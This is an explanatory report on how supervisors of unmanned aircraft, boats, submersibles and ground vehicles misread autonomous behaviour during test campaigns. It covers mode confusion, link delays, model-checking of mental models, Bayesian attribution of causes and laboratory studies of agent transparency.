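# How Human Supervisors Interpret the Autonomous Behaviour of Unmanned Vehicles During Tests

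## Who supervises an unmanned vehicle under test, and what they can see

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submersible or ground vehicle that carries no crew. People steer the simplest ones from a distance. More automated vehicles follow a route, avoid obstacles and change their plans when something unexpected happens, while a person watches from a control station. That person is a supervisor, who can intervene but does not steer continuously. An intervention is any action a person takes to override, redirect or stop the vehicle. Autonomous behaviour is whatever the vehicle does by its own logic, without a command for that particular action.

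Before an unmanned vehicle enters service, its makers and buyers put it through a test campaign, a planned series of trials in simulation or in the field. The people who supervise these trials have to judge from a distance, usually from a screen, what the automation is doing and whether it is doing it properly. They sometimes misjudge it, and may then fail to prevent an accident or may stop a vehicle that was behaving as its designers intended. Either mistake can affect the final assessment of the vehicle.

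Draper and van Breda, introducing the 2012 report of a NATO task group on unmanned vehicles, describe the supervisor's work as overseeing programmed events and managing unexpected changes to the automated plan. They think this work is harder when vehicles can depart from the plan on their own, because the supervisor must then quickly judge whether the vehicle's decision was appropriate and how it affects the rest of the mission. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, expected supervisors' attention to shift from the vehicle and its sensors to the goals and progress of the whole mission. They drew on interviews with 27 specialists in unmanned systems, five of whom worked at a military testing venue and helped settle the list of tasks involved in operating such a vehicle. This testimony covers what supervisors do and will need, but does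 not measure how well they do it.

### The people on a test day

Titles and duties vary between test ranges and between countries, and on a small trial one person may hold several of these jobs. A common arrangement looks like this:

| Role | May command | Mostly sees |
|---|---|---|
| Test director | The start, pause or end of a run, and the order of runs | The written plan for the run, summary displays, colleagues' voice reports |
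| Supervisor at the control station | Routes, tasks, changes of mode, a stop or a return | Map, telemetry, mode label, alarms, video from the vehicle |
| Safety operator, or external pilot for an aircraft | Manual control or an emergency stop, often over a separate radio link | The vehicle itself, from the runway edge, a chase boat or on foot |
| Autonomy engineer | Usually nothing during a run; changes the software between runs | Internal data: detected objects, candidate routes, software messages |
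| Range safety officer | The end of a run on safety grounds, including any device that forces the vehicle down or cuts its engine | The vehicle's position within the permitted area, other traffic |

The test team also includes evaluators, who score the run. The best-informed member of the team is rarely the one controlling the vehicle. The engineer might be able to explain a sudden turn but normally has no authority to command the vehicle, while the safety operator can stop it within a second or so but sees only its hull and wake, not what the software is doing. They therefore talk to each other over a voice channel, and the supervisor's beliefs about the vehicle come partly from what a colleague has just said.

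Much of this organisation comes from crewed flight test. In Aerospace Testing International, a trade magazine, Martin Rowe-Willcocks of the manufacturer BAE Systems says that the company tests unmanned aircraft exactly as it tests crewed ones, with roles that matured on the Harrier, Tornado, Hawk and Typhoon, and under a head of flight operations who is independent of the flight test team. The independence is plainly sensible, since somebody who can refuse a flight should have no stake in finishing the campaign. His further claim, that the only real difference is that the person in control sits somewhere else, is harder to accept once the vehicle makes decisions of its own. A test pilot commands most of what a Typhoon does and feels much of the rest through the seat. A supervisor has neither source of knowledge. (Rowe-Willcocks is a head of business development, and has some reason to stress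 continuity.)

In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly sort the people around an autonomous vehicle by what they contribute to safety, and several of their categories apply well to test ranges. A person who stands by to step in when something goes wrong performs a safety function, and anyone who relies on that function needs to argue that the person will perform it reliably. They think that discussions of autonomy often skip this argument. They also doubt that it is easy to make, because a supervisor who does very little for hours and must then act at once is more like a chemical plant operator than a pilot or an air traffic controller, whose work keeps them constantly engaged.

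Another of their categories is the interpreter, who puts the vehicle's state into words that other people can use. On a range this is usually the supervisor, speaking to air traffic control or nearby ships, so a false belief at the control station soon spreads to them. They also count the rescuer, a role that planners easily forget, and cite a British Army officer who died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed unmanned aircraft. Test teams also send people out to stranded vehicles, and those people need to know whether the vehicle might start moving again.

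### What the control station shows

Telemetry is the stream of measurements the vehicle transmits, such as position, speed, heading, fuel or battery charge, and temperatures. The map shows the vehicle as an icon, along with its planned route and the boundary of the permitted area. Alarms go off when values fall outside set limits. The screen also shows a mode label of a word or two, such as "hold" or "return", and often video.

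The mode label is important despite its small size. A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input or event. Suppose an unmanned boat in transit mode returns to its starting point when it loses its data connection, but in survey mode it finishes its search pattern before returning. A supervisor who is wrong about the mode, which is usually called mode confusion, will expect the wrong response even though the boat is working properly.

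Nearly everything on such a screen describes the vehicle's physical state and surroundings, with little about the reasons for its actions. Transparency is the extent to which a system shows people its state, its reasons, its expected next actions and its uncertainty. A station can show the vehicle's state in detail and almost nothing about the other three. Cook and Smallman concluded from their interviews that the displays of the time did not meet even users' existing needs, which they attributed partly to a habit of reusing old display formats for new jobs. For example, an instrument borrowed from the cockpit shows the angle at which an aircraft is banking, but not why the route planner commanded the bank. Test teams sometimes get the missing information from engineering screens that ordinary users will never have.

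### Delay, narrow links and silence

Even a well-designed screen can only show what reaches it.

A long-range unmanned aircraft typically communicates through a satellite. If the satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and back down. Supervisors therefore wait at least half a second to see the effect of a command, and video compression adds to the delay. Close to the test range, a direct radio link avoids the satellite delay, but when the aircraft banks, its wing or fuselage can block the antenna and interrupt the telemetry during the manoeuvre that supervisors want to watch.

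On the sea surface, bandwidth is often the tighter limit. An unmanned boat beyond the reach of shore radio may have only a narrow satellite connection, which can't carry continuous radar pictures or good video. Its designers therefore have it send a list of contacts, each with a position and a guess at what it is. The supervisor sees this list without the sensor data behind it, so if the software mistakes a breaking wave for a small craft, the map shows a small craft. The camera is only a partial check, because from three metres above the water its horizon is about six kilometres away, and spray and swell shorten its view further.

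Supervisors can see hardly anything of a vehicle under water. Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so submersibles communicate by sound, which travels at roughly 1,500 metres a second. At a range of three kilometres, a message takes two seconds each way. The more serious limit is that sound carries little data, often only brief status messages with long gaps between them. A submersible that moves at two metres a second and reports every five minutes covers 600 metres between reports. During that time, the control station either leaves the map icon at the last known position or moves it along an assumed path, and the supervisor has to remember which.

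A land vehicle's behaviour can be hard to interpret even from only fifty metres away. For example, a vehicle may stop at a patch of tall grass. The safety operator walking behind it can see that the grass would give way, but the laser scanner registers a solid surface and the software treats it as a wall. The operator and the supervisor can both see that the vehicle has stopped, but neither can see that the software has classified the grass as a wall unless somebody brings up the obstacle map. Trees and buildings can also block the radio, and the lost connection may look exactly like cautious driving.

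Lost link is the loss of the data connection between the vehicle and its control station. It usually triggers a pre-programmed response, such as climbing and circling, returning, surfacing or stopping. The vehicle then acts entirely by its own logic when the supervisor can see least of what it is doing, so the supervisor has to rely on remembering which response the team loaded before the test.

### Developmental tests, operational tests and experiments

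Developmental testing checks whether the vehicle meets its specification and where its faults lie. Engineers dominate it, the conditions are controlled, and a failed run can be useful. Operational testing checks whether the people who will use the vehicle can do their job with it in realistic conditions, and an evaluator independent of the developer usually judges the results. Experimentation explores what a vehicle or a way of using it might be good for, and may have no pass mark. The NATO group that Draper and van Breda introduce did experimentation, with 15 technology demonstrations across eight countries, including the control of ground vehicles for reconnaissance in Sweden, swarms of aircraft in France and an unmanned boat for amphibious operations in the United States. Many were live tests with real vehicles. The researchers met about every six months over three years to watch demonstrations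 and criticise them.

In a developmental test, the supervisor may have helped write the software or may be sitting next to the person who did. In an operational test, the supervisor may be a sailor with a few weeks of training. The sailor would probably misunderstand the vehicle more often, but the engineer tends to see the behaviour that the code was supposed to produce. Applying a finding about one group to the other requires further evidence.

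There is also some doubt about what is under test. Alexander and colleagues suggest, as a workable starting point, treating the vehicle and one responsible operator as a single system. They admit the danger that everybody then looks to one person when something fails. In the same paper, they advise safety engineers to begin by analysing the system without its pure safety features, including any operator who is there only for safety. For an operational test, the combined system seems the right object, since a supervisor will be there in service. For a developmental test, the second piece of advice is better, because the safety operator on the chase boat will not be there later, and a run that ended well only because of that operator is poor evidence about the unmanned boat.

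### What makes a test different from ordinary use

Supervisors work from a mental model, a working idea of how the vehicle's automation behaves, which they build by watching it. This model can become outdated overnight in a test campaign, because supervisors may get a new version of the automation with a paragraph of notes, whereas a pilot changing to a new type of aircraft gets a course and a manual. For example, a boat might give way on Monday when another vessel comes within 300 metres, and an engineer might raise the distance to 500 metres that evening. If the boat turns on Tuesday with no vessel within 300 metres, a supervisor with Monday's model will reasonably suspect a false detection.

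Test teams also create difficult conditions on purpose. They fly in the strongest wind the plan allows, cut the data link to see what happens, or send a crewed boat across the bow. Strange behaviour is a warning sign in ordinary service, but in these tests it is much of what the team wants to see, and an alarm may be ringing because the plan called for it. These tests may also feel safer than they are because the vehicle has no crew. Alexander and colleagues grant that, under a fixed standard of tolerable risk, an empty vehicle leaves some margin that a designer could use for cheaper components or less operator control, but they object that people count the same margin repeatedly.

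Calibrated trust means relying on the vehicle to a degree that matches what it can do in the current conditions. At the start of a test campaign, nobody yet knows what it can do in those conditions, because the campaign is meant to find out. The supervisor therefore has to decide how long to let a doubtful manoeuvre continue with no record to base the decision on.

The supervisor keeps the test safe and also helps explain what happened during it. If the supervisor stops an unmanned boat 200 metres from another vessel, the log will contain an intervention, and someone will have to write down whether it was necessary. The supervisor will normally give the first account of why it happened.

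### Three questions and an answer key

A supervisor has interpreted the vehicle's behaviour correctly if they are right about what it is doing, why it is doing it, and what it will do next.

These three questions overlap with situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The questions concern only the automation, while situation awareness also covers the weather, other traffic and the state of the test team.

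Take the boat once more. It slows and turns to the right. The map shows the curve, the mode label has not changed, the last video frame shows empty water, and no alarm has sounded. The supervisor can say what the boat is doing. As to why, there are at least four candidates:

- It is giving way to the crewed boat, in which case it should return to its route once that boat has passed.
- It has mistaken a wake for a vessel, and may straighten up in a few seconds and then do the same thing again.
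- It has come to the edge of the permitted area and will follow the boundary.
- It has lost its link, the screen has not caught up, and it is on its way home.

A supervisor who misunderstands why a vehicle acted will often, but not always, mispredict what it does next. For example, a supervisor might think the vehicle turned because of the crewed boat, when the software was reacting to the boat's wake. That supervisor may still predict the next half-minute correctly while learning something false about the vehicle.

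These questions can be answered because the vehicle keeps logs. Its computer records the mode, the objects it detected, the route it selected and the time of each, and after the run an evaluator can compare these records with what the supervisor said or did at that moment. A misreading is a supervisor's belief about the vehicle's state, reason or next action that the logs show to be false. By this definition, a supervisor who says "I don't know why it turned" has not misread the vehicle, and neither has one who understands its decision but thinks it was a bad one.

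The key is incomplete. Clocks on the vehicle and at the control station may differ by more than the duration of the events in question, and the log contains only the detail that the engineers built into it. If a rule triggered the turn, the log can record which one. If a neural network, a program that has learned from examples instead of following written rules, classified a patch of sea as a vessel, the log may hold a label and a score but nothing about what in the image produced them, so the evaluator can trace the reason for the turn no further. The vehicle's next action normally settles the third question, but an intervention prevents that action. The evaluator then has to rely on the plan that the vehicle had recorded up to that point, or run the same software on the same data in simulation to see where the boat would have gone.

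## Why a supervisor can misread a vehicle that works as designed

Logs can show that a supervisor was wrong about a vehicle, but rarely how the mistake came about. Carelessness explains some cases, but others involve attentive, trained people and a vehicle that worked as designed. The best explanations for those cases come from psychologists and engineers who studied people watching automation in chemical plants and airliner cockpits, well before unmanned vehicles became common.

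### Watching a machine that rarely needs help

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who automate a job because people are unreliable still leave people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. One of those tasks is checking that the automation is working. Citing vigilance experiments, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

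This predicts that someone supervising an unmanned boat on a ten-hour survey run will miss a subtle change in its behaviour unless an alarm signals it. The prediction is weaker for a developmental test in which something happens every few minutes. Bainbridge expected operators who handle frequent alarms to stay practised. So the risk should be greatest in endurance trials and late in a test campaign, when the vehicle has become reliable enough that little happens.

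Her account of memory applies to both. A person in active control keeps in mind the results of recent predictions and decisions about the process, which take time to build up. Plant operators who controlled by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who looks up when an alarm sounds has not prepared this way and must decide with very little information.

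Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose weed wraps around one of an unmanned boat's two propellers. The autopilot holds the course by applying more and more rudder, and the track on the map stays straight for twenty minutes. Then the rudder reaches its limit and the boat swings off course. The supervisor sees a sudden turn and looks for something that has just happened. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

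Bainbridge thought that checking the automation's decisions was harder still. If designers use software to choose routes because it can weigh more factors than a person can, the supervisor cannot verify each choice in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Supervisors would therefore be likely to stop some sound manoeuvres that look odd and allow some bad ones that look ordinary. Bainbridge proposed making the computer decide with methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient.

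*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identified attention and working memory as critical limits on how people take in and interpret information. A supervisor who is speaking to the range safety officer when the mode label changes may miss the change, and will then interpret everything that follows as if the old label still applied. The theory therefore predicts more misreadings when the voice channel is busy, and on a test day it is often busy when something interesting is happening.

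Trust affects where people direct their attention. In a 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. Well-calibrated trust in one task can also spread to another. For example, a supervisor who has watched forty faultless transits may trust the vehicle to avoid obstacles, even though those transits barely tested that ability. Bainbridge expected that operators would no longer monitor effectively after a long period of acceptable performance, but she advised against using artificial failures to keep them alert, because they would then distrust the system. Test teams inject failures for other reasons, but doing so may still make supervisors distrust the vehicle.

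### Modes that change by themselves

Bainbridge's operator has trouble staying attentive. Pilots of highly automated airliners are often busy and alert, and they misread their automation too.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, started from the older idea of a mode error, in which a person does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Early devices changed mode only when somebody operated them. A flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route, also changes mode when it reaches a target altitude or acts to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The pilot has to follow changes that nobody on board commanded at that moment. A pilot who misses one can take a wrong action or fail to act when needed. For a supervisor who mostly watches, failing to act is probably the greater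 danger.

Sarter and Woods describe the 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore. If a pilot of that aircraft type selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier, the automation switched to a descent mode that put the engines at idle and did not apply programmed altitude limits. The same selection did not have this effect when the aircraft was farther from the earlier altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to that altitude. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact.

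In a simulator study, twenty airline pilots flew a mission with events chosen to probe their understanding of the automation. During an aborted take-off, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust. A few of these pilots could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing, so they had the knowledge but failed to use it. When the aircraft lost the radio signal that guides it down to the runway, about half did not know how this would affect the automation, and many had trouble noticing the loss. Only five pilots knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, had become available.

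The experimenters built the scenario around likely weak points, so these figures don't measure how often pilots make mistakes on an ordinary flight. This design makes the figures more relevant to test ranges, where teams build their scenarios in much the same way. Most of the problems arose in unusual situations with little time to think. Sarter and Woods remark that well-engineered automation performs well in routine conditions, so its users seldom practise for unusual ones.

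Sarter and Woods trace the problems to faulty mental models and to displays that reveal too little about what the automation is doing. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, the version they later published in a journal, presents this as a drawback of flexibility, because every extra mode gives the supervisor more to know and keep track of. Supervisors of unmanned vehicles can have even more to follow. Alexander and colleagues expected autonomous systems to have more complicated states and more complicated responses to those states, so that the limit would become what people can control rather than what they can build.

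### Comparing the vehicle with the supervisor's model of it

An automation surprise occurs when the vehicle does something that doesn't fit the supervisor's mental model. Engineers can look for possible surprises before they occur by listing the machine's states and the smaller set of states in the user's mental model, then checking where the two lead to different expectations. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed one such method, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the American research institute SRI, developed another.

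An invented boat whose software has four states illustrates the comparison. In the transit state, the boat follows its route; in avoid, it leaves the route to keep clear of a contact; in hold, it stays near one position; and in return, it goes back to the launch point. The display shows the same label, "AUTO", for transit, avoid and hold.

| Software state | Label | If the link drops | If the supervisor sends a new waypoint |
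|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | AUTO | Returns at once | Turns towards it at once |
| Avoid | AUTO | Finishes the manoeuvre, then returns | Stores it until the contact is clear |
| Hold | AUTO | Stays where it is | Turns towards it at once |
| Return | RETURN | Continues to return | Ignores it |

The supervisor has mostly seen the boat in transit and thinks of it as having two states: AUTO, in which it goes where the supervisor sends it and comes home if the link drops, and RETURN, in which it is already coming home.

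The supervisor's model and the software's can diverge after only two events. They agree at first, with the boat in transit and the supervisor expecting AUTO behaviour. A contact then appears and the software moves to avoid it, but the label does not change, so the supervisor still expects AUTO behaviour. The supervisor sends a new waypoint and expects a turn, but the boat carries on. The supervisor may now conclude that the command failed to arrive, send it again, or stop a boat that is keeping clear of another vessel. In another sequence, the supervisor orders a hold and the link then drops. The supervisor expects the boat to return home, but it stays where it was.

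The general test is short. Let *d(s)* be the label for software state *s*, and *r(s, e)* the vehicle's response to event *e* in that state. The label is sufficient if, for any two states *s* and *t*,

*d(s) = d(t)* implies *r(s, e) = r(t, e)* for every event *e* that matters to the supervisor.

Transit and avoid respond differently to a new waypoint. Transit and hold respond the same way to a new waypoint but differently to a lost link. A shared label is harmless when the responses are the same, and a good mental model leaves out details that make no difference to its user. When the responses differ, closer attention to the label will not help, because the label does not show which mode the boat is in. The supervisor might still tell hold from transit by the boat's speed on the map if position reports arrive often enough, but a submersible's may not.

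Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, automated the search for such problems with model checking. This method explores every combination of states that a system can reach, while a simulator trial can cover only a small sample. He tried it on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet and had armed the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot entered a mode for levelling off and disarmed the altitude limit. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which returned the autopilot to an ordinary climb, now without a limit. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft went through the altitude. It levelled off about 500 feet too high. The limit had in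 fact armed, but the autopilot had then disarmed it, and the only sign was that a small display window went blank.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables and added a third to represent a plausible pilot belief that an armed limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. The program found the sequence in about a quarter of a second. He then applied a repair that two other researchers had proposed after examining the design by hand, and the program found another mismatch, which the repair had introduced. Correcting that exposed a third mismatch, and one more change brought the two models into agreement. This should concern anyone who changes a vehicle's software between test days, because the system had only a handful of states and each repair looked sensible.

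Rushby also simulated a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at random, which produced many mismatches. A light showing whether the limit was armed prevented surprises after the pilot's own actions, as long as the pilot looked at it before every action. Rushby regarded a false belief between actions as unimportant, since the pilot would correct it before acting. This seems right for a pilot about to press a button, but a supervisor may not press anything for an hour, and may fail to intervene during that time because of a false belief.

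Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, apply the same kind of comparison to a system that was in service. When the autopilot wrongly trimmed the aircraft nose-down, pulling back on the control column stopped the trim motor. When MCAS, an automatic system that could also push the nose down, was moving the trim, pulling back did not stop it. A pilot who could not tell which system was acting could not predict what pulling would do, even though the behaviour was completely predictable to the designers. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. The hidden difference was only part of their difficulty, as Barshi and colleagues make clear: a faulty sensor had set off a stall warning during take-off, and the crew was confused before MCAS ever activated. (The landing logic of Watchkeeper, a British Army unmanned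 aircraft, also figures in accident investigations.)

With the formal method, the analyst has to guess a supervisor's mental model from training material or from experts, because nobody can observe it directly. Rushby accepts this limit because he wants to find designs that invite error, not to describe any particular person. He also notes that his approach does not cover people who cannot recall the right model or have too much to attend to. Bainbridge and Endsley are useful for those cases. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe such proofs as applying to an appropriately scaled model of a system, and a test team still has to show that the model resembles its vehicle. A table of states can specify what an unmanned boat does after its software detects a contact, but not whether the software will mistake a particular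 wave for a contact.

### The same turn on a day with a weak link

Even if the supervisor knows all four states and how the vehicle responds in each, a turn on the map can have several causes. The most likely cause depends on the day's conditions.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a vehicle turns off its track without sending a message. Before taking the turn into account, the supervisor estimates from earlier runs that an interruption to the route is due to avoidance with probability 0.70, a lost link with probability 0.20 and a fault with probability 0.10. These are the priors. A vehicle usually sends a message when it avoids something, so the probability of a silent turn is only 0.2 if the vehicle is avoiding something, compared with 0.6 if the link has dropped and 0.5 if there is a fault.

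By Bayes' rule, the probability of each cause after the turn is its prior times the chance of the turn under that cause, divided by the sum of these products for all three causes. For avoidance, the product is 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14. The other two products are 0.12 and 0.05, so the sum is 0.31 and the probability of avoidance is 0.14 / 0.31, or about 45%.

On another day the vehicle makes the same turn, but the test team is working at the edge of radio range, and the weak link changes the priors to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10.

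| Cause | Prior, good link | After the turn | Prior, weak link | After the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 0.70 | 45% | 0.40 | 19% |
| Lost link | 0.20 | 39% | 0.50 | 70% |
| Fault | 0.10 | 16% | 0.10 | 12% |

A supervisor who keeps the old priors will still attribute the turn to avoidance and expect the vehicle to resume its route. Under the weak-link numbers, that explanation is wrong about four times in five. A supervisor who has adjusted to the conditions will attribute the turn to a lost link and be wrong about three times in ten. Both supervisors saw the same turn on the same screen, and they may know the automation equally well.

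A small change in conditions can make a lost link a more likely explanation than avoidance. If the prior for a fault stays at 0.10, this happens once the prior for a lost link exceeds 0.225, barely above the 0.20 of the good day. The supervisor would not notice a sharp boundary there, and the map would not show one. Even on the good day, when avoidance is the best single guess, it is more likely to be wrong than right, so it would be reasonable to check the link before naming a cause.

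Supervisors do not do this arithmetic, and test teams seldom have figures this neat, but the calculation sets a standard for what the evidence supports. It also shows why experience can mislead. The supervisor's priors were sound when learned, but a test campaign keeps moving the vehicle away from the conditions in which the supervisor learned them. If the day's test plan says that the team intends to cut the link, reading it can help more than another week of practice. A message such as "avoiding contact" would help even more, provided that the software is right about the contact.

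### Four kinds of misreading

Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, attribute mode problems to mistaking the current mode, failing to grasp how the machine behaves in it, and failing to predict the consequences of the next change. Their list concerns modes, so it leaves out the reason for a particular manoeuvre, which a supervisor can get wrong while reading the mode correctly. It also helps to treat an unnoticed change separately. That gives four kinds of misreading, here for the invented boat:

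| Misreading | What the supervisor believes | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong state | The boat is in transit | The boat was in hold |
| Wrong reason | It turned for the fishing vessel | It turned because the link dropped |
| Wrong prediction | It will go to the new waypoint now | It stored the waypoint until the contact was clear |
| Unnoticed change | It has been in transit for the last ten minutes | It went from transit to avoid and back |

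A supervisor who misses a change is often wrong about the vehicle's current state, but in the table's example the boat has already gone back to transit. The supervisor is wrong only about the past ten minutes, and may never learn that the boat avoided anything. A supervisor can also be wrong about the state without missing a change, by misunderstanding what a label means. Even a supervisor who knows the state can wrongly predict what the vehicle will do next. Several of Sarter and Woods's pilots entered a new target and expected the aircraft to follow it, as a human colleague would have done, although they had not activated any mode that would use it.

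The remedies also differ. Separate labels for transit, avoid and hold would prevent many mistakes about the vehicle's state. A supervisor who infers the wrong reason for its behaviour needs a display of the actual reasons, which is one of the things researchers vary when they compare levels of agent transparency. Correcting wrong predictions may require training, a view of the planned route, or a change to the automation itself. None of these remedies helps a supervisor who was looking elsewhere when the change occurred. For that problem, Sarter and Woods suggested sounds or tactile signals, and displays that show the automation's recent history.

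An evaluator who records only "the operator misunderstood the vehicle" omits the details needed to choose among these. The team may then try the wrong remedy, such as retraining people to interpret a label that lacks the information they need.

### Whether "loss of situation awareness" explains anything

Investigators sometimes conclude that a crew flew into the ground because they had lost situation awareness. Critics object that this only renames the error, since the investigators infer the loss of awareness from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. The phrase sounds like a finding from psychology, and it puts the cause inside the person.

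The objection is a serious one. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a pattern across many industries in which people blame a failure on erratic individuals who supposedly undermined a sound system. Saying that a vehicle worked as designed can shift blame to the supervisor in the same way, when the design gave three behaviours one label. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats a mode error as a joint breakdown that requires both a user who has lost track and a machine that interprets the same input in different ways. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and argues that designers' procedures and automation work only because of the human variability they try to remove. Even Sarter and Woods, who rely on the idea of awareness, call situation awareness a generic label for a range of mental processes.

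Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness*, replies in part by reviewing how people have used the concept, including in training, design and error analysis. These uses show that it has been useful, but a relabelling can be useful too. A better reply is that awareness and outcome do not always match when they are measured separately. Four of the twenty pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator managed the automation entirely correctly during the aborted take-off, but one of them explained afterwards that he had been following standard procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing. He could not have combined a good outcome with poor understanding if poor awareness were just another name for a bad outcome. Rushby's search provides similar evidence from the machine's side, since it found mismatches that nobody had yet reported as errors.

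The objection still holds for many accident reports. Barshi and colleagues think the Lion Air captain may have concluded that his aircraft was not about to stall, but they say the transcript cannot confirm this. A test team has an advantage because it has the vehicle's logs and can question the supervisor. However, questioning the supervisor after the run is a weaker check than it seems, because by then the supervisor knows how the run ended.

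## Laboratory experiments on showing supervisors the vehicle's reasoning

Evaluators on a test range can rarely predict what a vehicle will do. In a laboratory, experimenters decide when the automation will be right or wrong, so they know the correct answer to anything they ask a participant. They can also compare how well people do when a display includes the vehicle's reasons and when it omits them. People usually do somewhat better with the reasons. Most of the clear results, though, come from tasks in which people approve or reject a plan. Fewer experiments have people watch a vehicle move, and their results are less consistent.

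### Three levels of transparency

Much of this research uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Barnes and colleagues set out in a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory. In this literature, an agent is automation that pursues a goal with some independence. The model specifies what a display would have to contain to support each of the three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goal and its plan. Level 2 adds its reasons, and Level 3 adds the outcome it projects and how uncertain that projection is.

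The invented boat that slowed and turned right could send these messages:

| Level | What it adds | Message on the supervisor's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State and plan | "Avoiding. Turning right to 095°, slowing to 6 knots." |
| 2 | Reasons | "Vessel 280 m ahead, crossing from the right. Minimum distance is 300 m." |
| 3 | Projected outcome and uncertainty | "Expect to be back on route in 90 seconds. 70% certain that the contact is a vessel and not a wake." |

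Even the Level 1 message corrects the fault in the boat's display, which used one label for transit, avoid and hold. The supervisor can also see from it that the boat is not returning home after a lost link. With Level 2, the supervisor knows which contact the boat is avoiding and can look for it in the video. Level 3 adds something the supervisor can check a minute and a half later.

If the software has mistaken a wake for a vessel, the Level 2 message will read "vessel", and the 70% will be the only sign that it might be wrong. That figure is useful only if the software is right about seven times in ten when it displays 70%, which a test team would have to verify.

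Experimenters add each level to the ones below it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a systematic review of 17 experiments, found that every experiment compared one display with another that showed the same information and more. If people do better with Level 3 than with Level 1, researchers therefore cannot tell whether showing the reasons, the projection or the uncertainty helped. Researchers have also disagreed about which information belongs to which level, so two experiments on "Level 2" may have tested different things.

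### Accepting or rejecting a plan

In an early experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup, and each participant worked with three levels of transparency. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that, in two experiments with a similar task, defending a base with land, air and sea vehicles, more transparency helped participants both to accept correct recommendations and to reject incorrect ones.

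Displaying uncertainty had more mixed effects. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface built on the SAT model, usability appeared to fall when the display included uncertainty, although performance rose and people relied more on key parts of the interface. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further. Neither result counts against displaying uncertainty, because a display that shows it ought to lower trust when the automation is likely to be wrong, and people may find such a display less pleasant to use. A test team that chose a display by asking supervisors which they liked might therefore choose a poor one.

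Chen and colleagues reviewed their own simulations and reported that performance improved consistently as agents became more transparent. The evidence was narrow at first. A review by DST Group, the Australian defence research organisation, listed five experiments that had varied the level of transparency, and Chen was an author of at least three. The wider sample that van de Merwe and colleagues collected includes several experiments in which transparency had no benefit and a few in which it had a drawback.

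Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments on a similar task, and their results are the most informative about mistakes. In the latest, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), 73 undergraduates were given 150 missions each. For each mission, the participant saw a map with two unmanned vehicles and had to send the better one to a search area. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could spot it, and the importance of these three factors changed from mission to mission. Conditions along the route, such as rain, improved or worsened a vehicle's scores. Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant had 24 seconds to agree or choose Plan B.

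The Recommender was wrong on 20% of missions, because it either left out a condition on the route or miscalculated the effect of one. With low transparency, participants saw only the weight it had given to travel time, fuel and visibility. With high transparency, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each, along with a bar chart of every score and the conditions it had taken into account. If the Recommender had left out rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart, so an attentive participant could find the error by comparing the two.

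Participants were more inclined to agree with the recommendations when transparency was high. They accepted 92% of the correct ones, compared with 88% when transparency was low, a difference of one or two out of the 40 correct recommendations in every 50. They did not catch significantly more of the wrong ones, even though the evidence was now on the screen, and in the raw figures they caught slightly fewer.

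Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general inclination to agree. Let *H* be the share of correct recommendations that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong recommendations that the same person accepts. The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0. Then

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)* and *c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*.

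A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a more negative *c* means a stronger bias towards agreeing. Suppose that a person accepts 30% of wrong recommendations with either display (an invented figure), while *H* rises from 0.88 to 0.92 as it did in the experiment. Then *d′* rises from 1.70 to 1.93 and *c* falls from −0.33 to −0.44. The higher *d′* would count as better judgement of the automation, even though the person accepts the same share of wrong recommendations with both displays.

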